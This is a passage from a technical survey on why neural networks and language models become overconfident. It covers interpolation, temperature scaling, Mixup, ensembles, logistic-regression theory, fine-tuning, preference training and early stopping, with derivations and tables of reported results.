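Mallinar and colleagues also derived all three cases for kernel regression. This method predicts a number by combining the training targets according to how similar their inputs are to the new one. The outcome depends on how fast the eigenvalues of the similarity function shrink. If the $i$th eigenvalue is proportional to $i^{-\alpha}$ with $\alpha > 1$, and the noise has variance $\sigma^2$, the test error of an interpolating fit approaches $\alpha\sigma^2$, compared with a minimum of $\sigma^2$. For the Laplace kernel in $d$ dimensions, $\alpha = 1 + 1/d$, so fitting the noise adds 20% to the minimum error in five dimensions and 10% in ten. The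 Gaussian kernel's eigenvalues shrink much faster, and its error grows without limit. A penalty on large weights makes the fit benign for all of these kernels. The derivation starts from an approximate formula from statistical physics.

Many proofs of benign overfitting assume that the data have more dimensions than there are examples. These proofs don't contradict the results above, which concern a fixed kind of data and a growing number of examples. But the network experiments used datasets of moderate size, so the behaviour with unlimited data is an extrapolation.

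### Confidence around the training examples

A mislabelled training example can make a network repeat the wrong label on new inputs only if it affects the network's output some distance away. In *A Uniform Confidence Phenomenon in Deep Learning and its Implications for Calibration*, Chidambaram and Ge (2023) measured that distance. They trained five architectures, from ResNet-18 to ConvNeXt, on sets of 5,000 images until they interpolated. For each training image, they found the nearest image with a different label, moved away from the original in 500 random directions, and averaged the probability the network gave the original label. This average stayed almost exactly 1 up to about 0.2 to 0.3 of the distance to the nearest differently labelled image, and then began to fall. The same pattern held for almost every training image, and for networks trained on random labels.

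The distances are large compared with the shift of about 0.1 that, in earlier work on adversarial examples, could change a network's answer if its direction was carefully chosen. The nearest image with a different label was at least about 10 units away. But random directions are a weak test. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, so a random step of length 2.5 typically moves it only about 2.5/√3,072 = 0.045 towards any particular other image, and the result looks like the same photograph with faint static. Real test images differ from training images in much more systematic ways, so the experiment does not show that confidence stays near 1 all the way to them.

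### Why one temperature can fail when classes overlap

*On the Limitations of Temperature Scaling for Distributions with Overlaps* (Chidambaram and Ge, 2024) proves that even the best possible temperature can leave a large error. Its basic example has $k$ classes, each with inputs spread evenly over an interval on a line. The intervals overlap in pairs, and an input in an overlap is equally likely to belong to either class.

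Consider a training example in such an overlap, and suppose its label is the first of the two classes. The network has fitted it, so the first class has a large logit $a$. To keep the algebra short, let every other class have the same logit $b$, including the second class of the pair. At temperature $T$, the second class gets the probability

$$q = \frac{e^{b/T}}{e^{a/T} + (k-1)\,e^{b/T}} < \frac{1}{k-1}$$

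Raising the temperature takes probability away from the first class but spreads it equally over all the others, so the second class gets only $1/(k-1)$ of it. If the logits barely change near the training example, the same is true for new inputs there, half of which belong to the second class. The best temperature gives the first class a probability of ½ and divides the rest equally among the others, for an average loss of $\ln 2 + \tfrac12 \ln(k-1)$, compared with the ideal loss of $\ln 2$.

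| Number of classes | Ideal loss | Loss after the best temperature | Loss of a uniform guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 10 | 0.693 | 1.792 | 2.303 |
| 100 | 0.693 | 2.991 | 4.605 |
| 1,000 | 0.693 | 4.147 | 6.908 |

Chidambaram and Ge prove that the excess loss grows at least in proportion to $\ln k$ and to the size of the overlap, for a broad family of distributions in any number of dimensions. Their description of the rescaled network as asymptotically no better than random is true of the growth rate, but in the table it clearly beats a uniform guess whenever there are more than two classes.

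The theorem also concerns all the predicted probabilities, not just the highest. Near the training example, the best temperature gives a confidence of ½ and the prediction is right half the time, so the top-class ECE there is zero. But when there are many classes, the only other class that could be correct gets almost no probability.

### How far the assumptions hold

The theorem requires the correct logit to exceed all others by more than $\ln k$ on every training example. In Chidambaram and Ge's experiments with ResNeXt-50 networks, the average gap between the two largest logits was 14.2 on CIFAR-10, where $\ln k$ is 2.3, and 13.2 on CIFAR-100, where it is 4.6. Interpolating networks evidently meet this condition by a wide margin, at least on average.

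The next assumption is more doubtful. It requires the wrong logits to differ from each other by at most a fixed constant, so the network must have almost no preference for the overlapping class over unrelated ones. Chidambaram and Ge did not report the spread of the wrong logits. A network trained on photographs probably gives a blurred cat a higher logit for "dog" than for "truck". If the overlapping class had a logit halfway between the top one and the rest, the best temperature would give a loss of 2.30 instead of 4.15 with 1,000 classes.

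The proof also requires a fixed share of new inputs to fall so close to a training example that the network's logits are nearly the same for both. This is easy to arrange when the inputs lie on a line and there are many training examples. For photographs, the evidence is again an experiment with random directions, but the theorem concerns nearby images from the same class. Chidambaram and Ge acknowledge that a proper justification would need guarantees about how densely the examples cover each neighbourhood.

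### Mixup

Mixup is a training method that blends pairs of examples and their labels in the same random proportion. If a blended image is 70% cat and 30% dog, the loss is lowest when the network gives "cat" a probability of 0.7, which corresponds to a margin of only 0.85 between the two logits. The loss on a blended example is therefore lowest at finite logits, unlike the loss on an ordinary training example.

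In the example with overlapping intervals, an input in an overlap lies between many pairs of training points. Some pairs put most of the weight on the first class and others put it on the second, so on average both classes get a substantial probability and unrelated classes get almost none. Chidambaram and Ge prove that the excess loss then stays below a constant, regardless of the number of classes or how much they overlap. The constant need not be small, and the proof assumes that the network's predictions are not too confident on inputs that no blend can produce.

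Blends of two points cover whole intervals on a line but only thin segments in $d$ dimensions, so the general theorem blends $d + 1$ examples at a time, which would be 3,073 images for CIFAR-10. The theorem also allows only blends of nearby examples. Chidambaram and Ge concede that blending so many examples is impractical and conjecture that two images are enough for real networks. In their image experiments, blending more than three images made the networks underconfident.

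They compared ordinary ResNeXt-50 training with Mixup on image datasets, in some cases after relabelling part of each class as a partner class. These are the average test losses:

| Dataset | Relabelled | Ordinary training | Ordinary, with fitted temperature | Mixup | Uniform guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0% | 2.21 | 2.01 | 0.82 | 2.30 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50% | 6.57 | 5.95 | 1.77 | 2.30 |
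| CIFAR-100 | 0% | 6.02 | 5.50 | 2.46 | 4.61 |
| SVHN | 50% | 4.61 | 4.18 | 1.50 | 2.30 |

The column for fitted temperatures doesn't show what a good temperature achieves, because three of its four losses are far above the loss of a uniform guess. The best temperature can never do worse than a uniform guess, since a very high temperature makes all probabilities equal. The fitted temperature also lowered the loss by about 9% each time. These losses are dominated by confident mistakes, whose loss is roughly proportional to $1/T$, so the fit probably stopped at a temperature near 1.1 when a much higher one was needed. The experiment therefore doesn't confirm the theorem.

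The paper shows that Mixup can greatly reduce overconfidence without recalibration. On unmodified CIFAR-10, the test ECE was 0.071 with Mixup and 0.232 with ordinary training. On unmodified SVHN, however, ordinary training had the lower ECE, 0.071 against 0.092. Mixup also struggled on artificial data with two heavily overlapping classes in 300 dimensions, where its loss was 0.82. Blending five points at a time lowered the loss to 0.74, but always predicting one half would have given 0.69.

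### Averaging several networks

If each interpolating network acts like a random draw from the label probabilities, averaging many draws recovers the probabilities themselves. In the example, about 80% of a large group of networks would predict 1 for any given input. Their average prediction would be 0.8, with the ideal loss, which no temperature could achieve for a single network. This assumes that the networks make their mistakes independently:

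| Networks | Accuracy of the majority vote | Squared error of the average prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68.0% | 0.320 |
| 5 | 76.5% | 0.192 |
| 11 | 79.3% | 0.175 |
| Unlimited | 80.0% | 0.160 |

Small groups of networks remain overconfident. Five networks all predict 1 for about a third of the inputs, and their average confidence on those inputs is 1, although they are right only 80% of the time.

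Kaplun, Malach and colleagues (*Knowledge Distillation*) trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 after relabelling 20% of the images in a class-dependent way, for example cats as dogs. A single network reproduced the noise on test images, but the noise virtually disappeared when they combined ten networks. They also prove that the majority vote of enough samplers approaches the best possible classifier. For label probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 and a tolerated error of 5%, the theorem's guarantee requires about 180 networks, far more than the ten used in the experiment.

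Running ten networks for every prediction takes a lot of computation. Kaplun and colleagues therefore used them to label a large set of new images, choosing one of the ten at random for each image, and trained a single network on the result. That network did not reproduce the noise either. Its training labels were as noisy as the original ones, but according to the researchers' theory, a network can learn the most probable label from a large enough set of new examples.

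### Disagreement and test error

Two networks that each draw labels at random will often disagree, and the rate at which they do so reveals their error. Suppose that a large group of networks votes for class 0 with share $q$ on some set of inputs. Two members picked at random disagree when one predicts 0 and the other 1, which happens with probability $2q(1-q)$. If the group is calibrated, the true label is 0 for a share $q$ of these inputs. A single member is then wrong with probability

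$$q(1-q) + (1-q)q = 2q(1-q)$$

The true label acts like the prediction of one more member. In the example, the disagreement and the test error are both $2 \times 0.8 \times 0.2 = 0.32$.

Nakkiran and Bansal had found that two networks trained on separate data agree with each other about as often as they agree with the true labels. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, gave the proof above and extended it to any number of classes. They also found that the match nearly holds for networks trained on the same data with different random seeds. These are their results for ResNet-18 networks trained on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images:

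| What differs between the networks | Test error | Disagreement | Calibration error of 100 networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data and initial weights | 0.336 | 0.348 | 0.044 |
| Initial weights only | 0.337 | 0.307 | 0.098 |
| Order of the training data only | 0.335 | 0.302 | 0.101 |

The last column pools the errors over all classes, which makes it stricter than ECE. Jiang and colleagues prove that the gap between disagreement and test error can't exceed it. Networks trained on the same data disagree with each other less often than they misclassify test examples, probably because they have all fitted the same wrong or unusual labels. Averaging them therefore removes less of the noise than averaging networks trained on separate data.

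With two networks instead of 100, the calibration error was above 0.42 in every case, yet the disagreement between a single pair still estimated the test error well. Jiang and colleagues could not fully explain this. Disagreement also matches the test error only on average, since networks disagree more than they err on some images and less on others.

An interpolating network whose confidence is close to 1 has a test ECE close to its test error, so the disagreement between two such networks should also roughly estimate their overconfidence, without labelled test data. For the networks in the last row, disagreement would underestimate the test error by about three percentage points.

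The method is least reliable when the test data differ from the training data. Jiang and colleagues trained networks on one of four kinds of picture (photographs, art, cartoons and sketches) and tested them on the others. Disagreement roughly matched test error for pretrained networks, except in three combinations, such as training on photographs and testing on sketches. *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"* (Kirsch and Gal, 2022) shows that the calibration of a group of networks can deteriorate as their disagreement rises, which is when an estimate of the error matters most. Checking the calibration on a new dataset requires labels, and with labels one could measure the error directly.

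## How far interpolation explains overconfidence

Carrell and colleagues' comparison of training on repeated and fresh images is good evidence that repeatedly fitting the same examples makes a network overconfident. Having too many parameters is a common but less convincing explanation, because small models that cannot fit their training data are often overconfident too, and language models with billions of parameters are often well calibrated until they are fine-tuned.

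### Logistic regression with plenty of data

Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence*, proved that ordinary logistic regression is overconfident even when it has far more examples than weights. In their setting, each example has $d$ inputs drawn from a standard normal distribution, and its label is 1 with probability $\sigma(w_* \cdot x)$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function. Logistic regression uses the same formula, so with unlimited data it would find the true weights $w_*$ and be perfectly calibrated.

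In the theorem, $n$ and $d$ grow together at a fixed, small ratio $d/n$. When the fitted model predicts a probability $p$ above one half, the true frequency is lower than $p$ by about $C_p \cdot d/n$, where $C_p$ is positive for every such $p$. The overall calibration error is also proportional to $d/n$.

The cause is error in the fitted weights $\hat{w}$. Let $\theta$ be the angle between $\hat{w}$ and $w_*$, and let $Z$ be a standard normal random number. Among all inputs for which the model predicts $p$, the true frequency of the label 1 is

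$$\mathbb{E}_Z\left[\sigma\left(\frac{\|w_*\|}{\|\hat{w}\|}\cos\theta \cdot \sigma^{-1}(p) + \|w_*\|\sin\theta \cdot Z\right)\right]$$

If the fit were perfect, the lengths would be equal, the angle would be zero and the formula would give $p$. Take 2,000 examples with 100 inputs each, and true weights of length 1. This is ten times as many examples as a classifier with 100 weights can fit with even odds when the labels are random, so it has no realistic chance of interpolating. The fit still goes wrong, in these steps:

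1. Each fitted weight misses its true value by a random amount with a variance of about 0.0024. Over the 99 directions at a right angle to $w_*$, the squared errors add up to about 0.24. Along $w_*$ itself, the fit overshoots by about 5%.
2. The fitted weights therefore have a length of 1.05 along the true direction and 0.49 across it. Their total length is 1.16, and they point 25 degrees away from the true weights.
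3. A prediction of 0.75 corresponds to a logit of 1.10. Part of that logit comes from the meaningless direction, and on such inputs the true logit averages only 0.86.
4. The true logit varies around 0.86 from one input to the next. The logistic curve flattens out for positive logits, so this variation lowers the average probability a little further, to about 0.70.

The model thus predicts 75% where the true frequency is about 70%, and 90% where it is about 84%. The errors in individual weights are of order $1/\sqrt{n}$ and have random signs, but their squares always increase the length and the angle, so the gap is of order $d/n$.

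Bai and colleagues simulated this case, with $n = 2{,}000$ and $d = 100$, and found overconfidence at every confidence level. The reliability diagram resembled that of a large ResNet on ImageNet, although the two models' confidences were distributed quite differently. With $d$ still at 100, they then varied $d/n$ from 0.01 to 0.25. Overconfidence increased with $d/n$, and the average of five runs was almost identical to the theoretical curve.

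They also tested real images, fitting multiclass logistic regression to the 25,000 training photographs from the first five CIFAR-10 classes. The model was overconfident on the test images. To test whether the mismatch between a linear model and photographs was the cause, they replaced the labels with random draws from the fitted model's own probabilities, which makes the linear model exactly right. The overconfidence got worse with these labels.

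So overconfidence requires neither interpolation nor an excess of weights. But in the theorem it still comes from the number of weights relative to the number of examples, so ten times as much data would shrink the gap to about a tenth. The effect is also small compared with the miscalibration of ResNet-110 on CIFAR-100.

The direction of the error also depends on the setting. If $d$ stays fixed while $n$ grows, the gap is about as likely to be negative as positive. Bai and colleagues replaced the logistic curve with one that steepens instead of flattening for small positive logits. This produced underconfidence, but only for predictions between 0.50 and 0.51. They expect penalising large weights to reduce the overconfidence of logistic regression in general, and note that the best penalty for calibration may differ from the best one for accuracy.

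### Adding parameters to a random-feature model

In plain logistic regression, every extra weight comes with an extra input, so Bai and colleagues could not tell whether the additional weights or the additional input dimensions cause overconfidence. Clarté, Loureiro and colleagues (2022) separated the two in *On double-descent in uncertainty quantification in overparametrized models*. Their model passes $d$ inputs through $p$ fixed random non-linear functions and trains only a final layer on top, using cross-entropy plus a penalty $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|^2$, so $p$ can vary while the data stay the same.

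They derived exact formulas for test error and calibration when the numbers of examples, inputs and features are all large, and confirmed them in simulations with 200 inputs. They used two examples per input and labels so noisy that even a classifier that knew the true probabilities would misclassify 33.2% of examples. Calibration in the table below is the gap between a prediction of 0.75 and the true frequency. The ECE behaved similarly.

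| How the penalty is chosen | Test error as features are added | Gap at a prediction of 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no penalty | Peaks at the interpolation threshold, then falls | Always overconfident, with a peak of 0.25 at the threshold |
| Lowest test error | Falls steadily | Always overconfident, rises and then falls |
| Lowest test loss | Slightly higher | Smaller, changes from overconfident to underconfident |
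| Highest evidence | About the same as for lowest loss | Close to zero, without a peak |

A gap of 0.25 is the worst case, in which the true frequency is one half and the model's confidence is unrelated to it. With a fixed number of examples, adding parameters beyond the interpolation threshold improves calibration. Tuning the penalty for accuracy removes the double descent in test error but not the peak in calibration error.

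Accuracy and calibration conflict because the penalty strength that gives the weights the best direction can leave them with too large a norm, which the error rate does not measure. Tuning the penalty to minimise the loss gives better probabilities but slightly lower accuracy. Berta and colleagues prove a related result for regularised logistic regression: calibration error and refinement error reach their minimums at different penalty strengths.

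The evidence is the probability that the model gives to the training labels, averaged over all possible weights, with the penalty acting as a prior belief about how large the weights are. Suppose ten identical inputs have seven labels of 1 and three of 0, and a single weight determines the probability of a 1. A very strong penalty holds the weight near zero, which gives these labels a probability of $0.5^{10}$, or 0.00098. A very weak penalty puts most of the average on huge weights, which make either the seven 1s or the three 0s practically impossible. The evidence is highest in between, where the penalty allows weights near 0.85, whose predicted probability of 0.7 matches the data. Comparing penalties by their evidence needs no validation set.

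Clarté and colleagues then averaged the predictions over plausible weights too, which accounts for the uncertainty about direction that made logistic regression overconfident. The averaged predictions were still overconfident when they used the penalty tuned for accuracy. Averaging also takes a lot of computation, because it requires sampling from a distribution over all the weights. In their model, the most practical combination was the penalty tuned for accuracy followed by temperature scaling. It had the lowest test error of the practical methods, a calibration gap of about 0.1% and no peak at the threshold.

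These results count against the simple claim that more parameters mean more overconfidence, at least for this model. However, the data are artificial and the features are random. A real network learns its features from the training data and can adapt them to individual examples.

### One pass over a large dataset

In 2021, Minderer and colleagues found that the newest large image classifiers were well calibrated, which was evidence against the simple claim that interpolation explains overconfidence. The volume of pretraining data did not explain their good calibration.

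For language models, the way they train offers a clearer explanation. Consider a group of two-class predictions in which the preferred class has a logit $m$ higher than the other. If we multiply all the logits by a factor $s$, the average loss of the group changes at the rate

$$\frac{dL}{ds}\bigg|_{s=1} = m\,(\text{confidence} - \text{accuracy})$$

Suppose the confidence is 0.9, so that $m = 2.2$. On examples the network has already fitted, its accuracy is 1 and the rate is −0.22, so larger logits lower the loss and training raises the confidence further. On new examples, its accuracy is 0.8 and the rate is +0.22, so training on them shrinks the logits.

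In a single pass over the training data, the accuracy in the formula is the accuracy on unseen text, so gradient descent itself corrects overconfidence. With repeated passes, it becomes the accuracy on examples the network has already seen, which approaches 1 as the network memorises them.

The number of weights does not appear in the formula. A network with ten billion weights could easily memorise a small collection of text, but one pass through ten trillion tokens gives it a thousand tokens per weight. A perfect fit is also impossible because the same opening words continue differently in different documents. Only text that occurs many times in the training data gives the network repeated opportunities to memorise it.

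### Calibration of pre-trained language models

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* tested base and instruction-tuned models in more than 650 combinations of model, question set and answer style. The models ranged from half a billion to about 70 billion parameters and came from families including Qwen, Mistral and Llama. The questions covered trivia, hard factual knowledge and mathematics. For each question, the researchers sampled 50 answers, grouped those with the same meaning, and took the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. Their calibration error did not depend on their accuracy, which the researchers used as a stand-in for scale, and even those with under a billion parameters were well calibrated.

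Multiple-choice tests give similar but less consistent results. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, measured the calibration of six base models on MMLU, a test of four-option questions from 57 subjects. The ECE ranged from 4.0% for the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 to 10.3% for the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3. These figures pool the probabilities of all four options, so they are not directly comparable with the top-class ECE of image classifiers. Still, an ECE of 10% is not good calibration, so a single pass evidently does not guarantee good calibration on every task.

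Base models can also be underconfident. When they reasoned step by step through grade-school arithmetic problems, the most common of 50 sampled answers was almost always right, but it often made up only a modest share of the samples. The researchers' explanation doesn't involve interpolation. They argue that a model can adjust its confidence during pre-training only if it can predict its own distribution of answers before it starts writing, which it can't do on hard problems because it has to work out the answer first.

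### Repeated passes over a small dataset

A model that was too small to memorise its pre-training data is much larger than it needs to be to memorise its fine-tuning data. Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, fine-tuned three language models, each with eight billion parameters, on multiple-choice science questions. They used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices. With their settings, Llama 3 has about 6.8 million trainable weights, or about 6,000 for every question in the smallest dataset.

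| Dataset | Training questions | Llama 3 test error | Llama 3 test ECE | Qwen3 test error | Qwen3 test ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 1,119 | 18.7% | 17.2% | 8.5% | 8.1% |
| ARC-Easy | 2,251 | 7.2% | 6.5% | 2.7% | 2.4% |
| SciQ | 11,679 | 6.6% | 6.4% | 3.7% | 3.6% |

Here the ECE is about nine tenths of the test error or more in every case, including for Llama 3.1, the third model. This is close to the limit that interpolation predicts. If Llama 3 is overconfident in every bin, its average confidence on ARC-Challenge is 98.6%, compared with an accuracy of 81.3%.

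The models were better calibrated early in fine-tuning. On SciQ, Llama 3's accuracy rose from 93.0% to 93.4% between an early and a late stage, while its ECE rose from 2.8% to 6.3%. Qwen3 gained more accuracy, from 95.3% to 96.7%, and its ECE rose less, from 2.4% to 3.1%. Xie and colleagues saw the same pattern in a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on CIFAR-100. It ended with a test error of 12.4% and an ECE of 9.6%.

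The overconfidence carries over to questions from other sources. Xie and colleagues took the Llama 3 model fine-tuned on ARC-Easy and tested it on CommonsenseQA, a set of questions about everyday situations. Its error was 27.9% and its ECE 25.4%, so it was nearly certain of most of its wrong answers.

The table doesn't isolate the effect of dataset size, because the three sets also differ in difficulty. Calibration did not improve steadily with more data in an experiment that varied only the size. *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) reports that a small text classifier, fine-tuned on labels from a language model, had an ECE of 9.6% with a tenth of the data and 4.1% with a fifth. Its average confidence exceeded its accuracy by 4.8 points with a twentieth of the data and by 6.6 points with all of it, even though the researchers refitted temperatures on held-back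 rows each time. In the smallest run, they had only 14 items for this. The differences between sizes were about as large as those between random seeds, so the results are too noisy to show whether more data helps.

*Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) found that fine-tuning had no consistent effect on how well confidence ranks good outputs above bad ones. The study tested 216 combinations of three tasks (translation, question answering and mathematics), six models and twelve ways of computing a confidence score. Fine-tuning made the ranking worse in 112 combinations and better in 104, and 43 of the losses and 47 of the gains were statistically significant. This measure cannot detect the overconfidence that Xie and colleagues found, because a model that raises all its confidences towards 1 without changing their order would score the same as before. However, the study separately reports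 that fine-tuning tends to make scores based on token probabilities overconfident.

### Training on human preferences

Chat models are usually trained on human preferences after being fine-tuned on example answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model learns to produce answers with high rewards. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model on the pairs without a reward model. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 became less well calibrated during such post-training.

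This kind of training can cause overconfidence without any interpolation. The usual RLHF objective is the average reward minus a penalty of strength $\beta$ for moving away from a reference model $\pi_0$. Its exact optimum gives each answer $y$ with reward $r(y)$ a probability

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Suppose people prefer one answer to another 70% of the time, and the reference model already chooses it 70% of the time. A typical reward model gives the preferred answer a reward that is higher by ln(70/30), or 0.85. The trained model then chooses that answer 84% of the time with $\beta = 1$ and 99.99% of the time with $\beta = 0.1$, without having memorised any individual comparison. Unlike cross-entropy, the objective is not a proper loss, so its optimum need not reproduce the true proportions.

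Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, call this effect preference collapse. They argue that it extends from pairs of answers to multiple-choice questions, where the model puts nearly all the probability on one option whether or not that option is correct.

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* separates the two effects most cleanly. It compares three versions of the seven-billion-parameter model Mistral-7B: the base model, a version fine-tuned on example answers with cross-entropy, and that fine-tuned version after DPO. The first two were fairly well calibrated, but the DPO version was clearly not. Cross-entropy training on example answers therefore did little harm to calibration by itself, at least in a run that had not collapsed onto its training data as Xie and colleagues' models had. The comparison covers only one family of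 models, so it would be worth repeating.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared six base models with their published instruction-tuned versions, so their comparison does not separate the effect of training on example answers from the effect of training on preferences. For the last column, they also put the question in chat format.

| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, tuned | ECE, base | ECE, tuned | ECE, tuned, chat format |
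|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% | 68.8% | 6.6% | 11.8% | 16.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0% | 78.6% | 5.7% | 8.0% | 10.9% |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.7% | 69.8% | 4.3% | 24.0% | 24.2% |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4% | 82.1% | 4.0% | 11.3% | 13.7% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5% | 57.0% | 6.2% | 38.4% | 42.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0% | 74.4% | 10.3% | 22.3% | 24.5% |

Tuning raised the ECE of every model, by 13.1 percentage points on average, although accuracy also improved. In each family, ECE rose less for the larger model, the opposite of what one would expect if the number of parameters caused the problem. The chat format added another 2.7 points on average. Part of the reason seems to be that models are more confident in answers presented as their own. When the researchers attributed the same answer to the model instead of the user, the model's average confidence was 16 to 27 points higher, depending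 on how they asked for it.

*Mapping from Meaning* (2025) adds that the RLHF-trained chat version of Llama 2 is more sensitive to question wording than the base model, and suggests that post-training may cause a form of overfitting. The two effects may therefore not be entirely separate in practice. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points to incentives instead. Most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so developers who train for high scores reward confident guessing.

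Fine-tuning on a specific subject can repair the miscalibration caused by preference training. Xiao and colleagues took aligned models with an ECE of 14.2% to 20.1% and trained them further on question-and-answer data, in some cases with an added penalty for miscalibration. The ECE fell to between 2.4% and 6.5%. They argue that training on correct answers mostly lowers the confidence in wrong options that preference collapse had raised. Beyond some point, though, a model fine-tuned further for accuracy can no longer be both more accurate and perfectly calibrated.

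## Early stopping, other losses and rescaling

Early stopping can keep an interpolating network's confidence informative by ending training before the weights grow too large. Training with a loss that stops rewarding larger logits can also help. Temperature scaling lets the logits grow during training and shrinks them afterwards, and practitioners often use it with the other two methods.

### Early stopping in noisy logistic regression

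When the training data are separable, the weight vector in logistic regression keeps getting longer during gradient descent. *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) compares an early point on this path with its limit. The inputs are normally distributed with mean zero, and the label is 1 with probability $\sigma(w_* \cdot x)$ for some true weights $w_*$, so the model has the right form for the data.

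The comparison matters most under two further conditions. First, the labels are noisy, meaning that the standard deviation of the true logit $w_* \cdot x$ stays below a fixed constant. When this standard deviation is 1, even a classifier that knew the true probabilities would misclassify about 32% of new examples. Second, the inputs vary in at least as many directions as there are training examples, so a linear classifier can fit every label, including the improbable ones.

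Wu and colleagues measure calibration error as the average squared gap between the model's probability and the true one, $\mathbb{E}\big[(p(x) - \mathbb{P}(y=1 \mid x))^2\big]$. This is stricter than ECE. If the two classes are equally common, a model that always predicts one half has an ECE of zero, even though this prediction is wrong for almost every input.

Their main theorem concerns a well-chosen early point. Let $n$ be the number of training examples and $\Sigma$ the covariance matrix of the inputs. Rank the directions of the inputs by how much each contributes to the variance of the true logit, and let $w_{*}^{(k)}$ be the part of the true weights in the top $k$ directions. Gradient descent starts from zero with a small fixed step size and stops when the training loss drops to the training loss of $w_{*}^{(k)}$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, its loss on new data then exceeds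 the lowest possible loss by at most a constant times

$$\sqrt{\frac{\max\{1,\ \operatorname{tr}(\Sigma)\,\|w_{*}^{(k)}\|^2\}\,\ln^2(n/\delta)}{n}} \;+\; \operatorname{Var}\big[(w_* - w_{*}^{(k)}) \cdot x\big]$$

The square-root term is the error from estimating $k$ directions from $n$ examples, and the variance term is the error from ignoring the other directions. If $k$ grows slowly enough with $n$, both go to zero.

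The predicted probabilities then approach the true ones too. For a single input, the excess cross-entropy is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true and predicted probabilities, which is at least twice their squared difference. The average squared calibration error is therefore at most half the excess loss. For example, if the excess loss is 0.02, the average squared difference is at most 0.01, which means a root-mean-square error of at most 0.1 in the probability.

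The proof rests on an inequality that holds for any fixed weights $u$. With $L$ the average training loss, $\eta$ the step size and $t$ the number of steps,

$$\frac{\|w_t - u\|^2}{2\eta t} + L(w_t) \;\leq\; L(u) + \frac{\|u\|^2}{2\eta t}$$

While the training loss is above $L(u)$, the inequality implies $\|w_t - u\| \leq \|u\|$, so $w_t$ is at most twice as long as $u$. Stopping when the loss reaches $L(u)$ therefore gives weights that fit the training data as well as $u$ does without being much longer. When the weights are limited in length, the training loss predicts the loss on new data well.

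If the true weights $w_*$ have finite length, one can stop a little later, when the training loss reaches that of $w_*$. In the classical case of $d$ equally variable inputs and true weights of moderate length, the excess loss then shrinks like $d/n$ instead of $\sqrt{d/n}$, up to logarithmic factors. Wu and colleagues point out that neither bound describes the exact trade-off between stopping too early and too late.

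### What happens without stopping

If the same run continues indefinitely, the loss on new data grows without limit and the calibration error stays above a positive constant. Wu and colleagues prove this for any sequence of weight vectors whose norm grows without limit while their direction converges, as happens with gradient descent on separable data.

The loss grows because, with noisy labels, every direction misclassifies some new examples. The calibration error stays positive because every predicted probability tends to 0 or 1. In that limit, the squared gap between the predicted and true probabilities is at least the square of the less likely label's probability. That square averages about 0.12 over the inputs when the true logit has a standard deviation of 1.

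Interpolation also harms accuracy in some of these problems. Wu and colleagues consider cases in which the true logit depends on only a few directions and the inputs vary in roughly $n \ln n$ of them. With high probability, every linear classifier that fits all the training labels has an error rate that exceeds the lowest possible rate by at least a constant times $1/\sqrt{\ln n}$. Halving this bound requires raising the number of examples to the fourth power, for example from a thousand to a trillion. With early stopping, polynomially many examples are enough to reach a small excess error.

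This does not contradict the results on benign overfitting, which make different assumptions about the data. In a simulation by Wu and colleagues with 1,000 examples and 2,000 inputs, loss and error both rose once the model began to interpolate. By contrast, when Soudry and colleagues trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 for 4,000 epochs, its validation error kept falling while its validation loss more than doubled. CIFAR-10's labels are much less noisy than the simulation's, which is probably why the network could gain accuracy by fitting them all. On such data, stopping early enough to prevent overconfidence may reduce accuracy somewhat.

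The theorem guarantees that a good model lies somewhere on the path, but its stopping rule can't be used in practice because it compares the training loss with that of the true weights, which are unknown. With enough held-out data, the point with the lowest validation loss should be about as good. The calibration result also requires the true probabilities to follow a logistic curve. Without that assumption, the bound on the loss still holds but gives no guarantee about calibration.

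### Early stopping and weight decay

Stopping after $t$ steps has a similar effect to a weight decay penalty of strength $\lambda = 1/(\eta t)$. With a step size of 0.1, for example, 1,000 steps correspond to a penalty of 0.01. Let $u$ be the weights that minimise the penalised loss $L(w) + \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|^2$. Wu and colleagues prove that for any convex, smooth loss and a small enough step size,

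$$\|w_t - u\| \;\leq\; \tfrac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\,\|w_t\|$$

It takes only two inequalities to show this. One is the inequality above, applied to $u$:

$$\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\|w_t - u\|^2 + L(w_t) \leq L(u) + \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\|u\|^2$$

The other holds because $u$ minimises the penalised loss, which curves upwards at least as fast as its penalty:

$$L(u) + \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\|u\|^2 + \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\|w_t - u\|^2 \leq L(w_t) + \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\|w_t\|^2$$

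Adding them cancels the losses and leaves $\lambda\|w_t - u\|^2 \leq \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\|w_t\|^2$.

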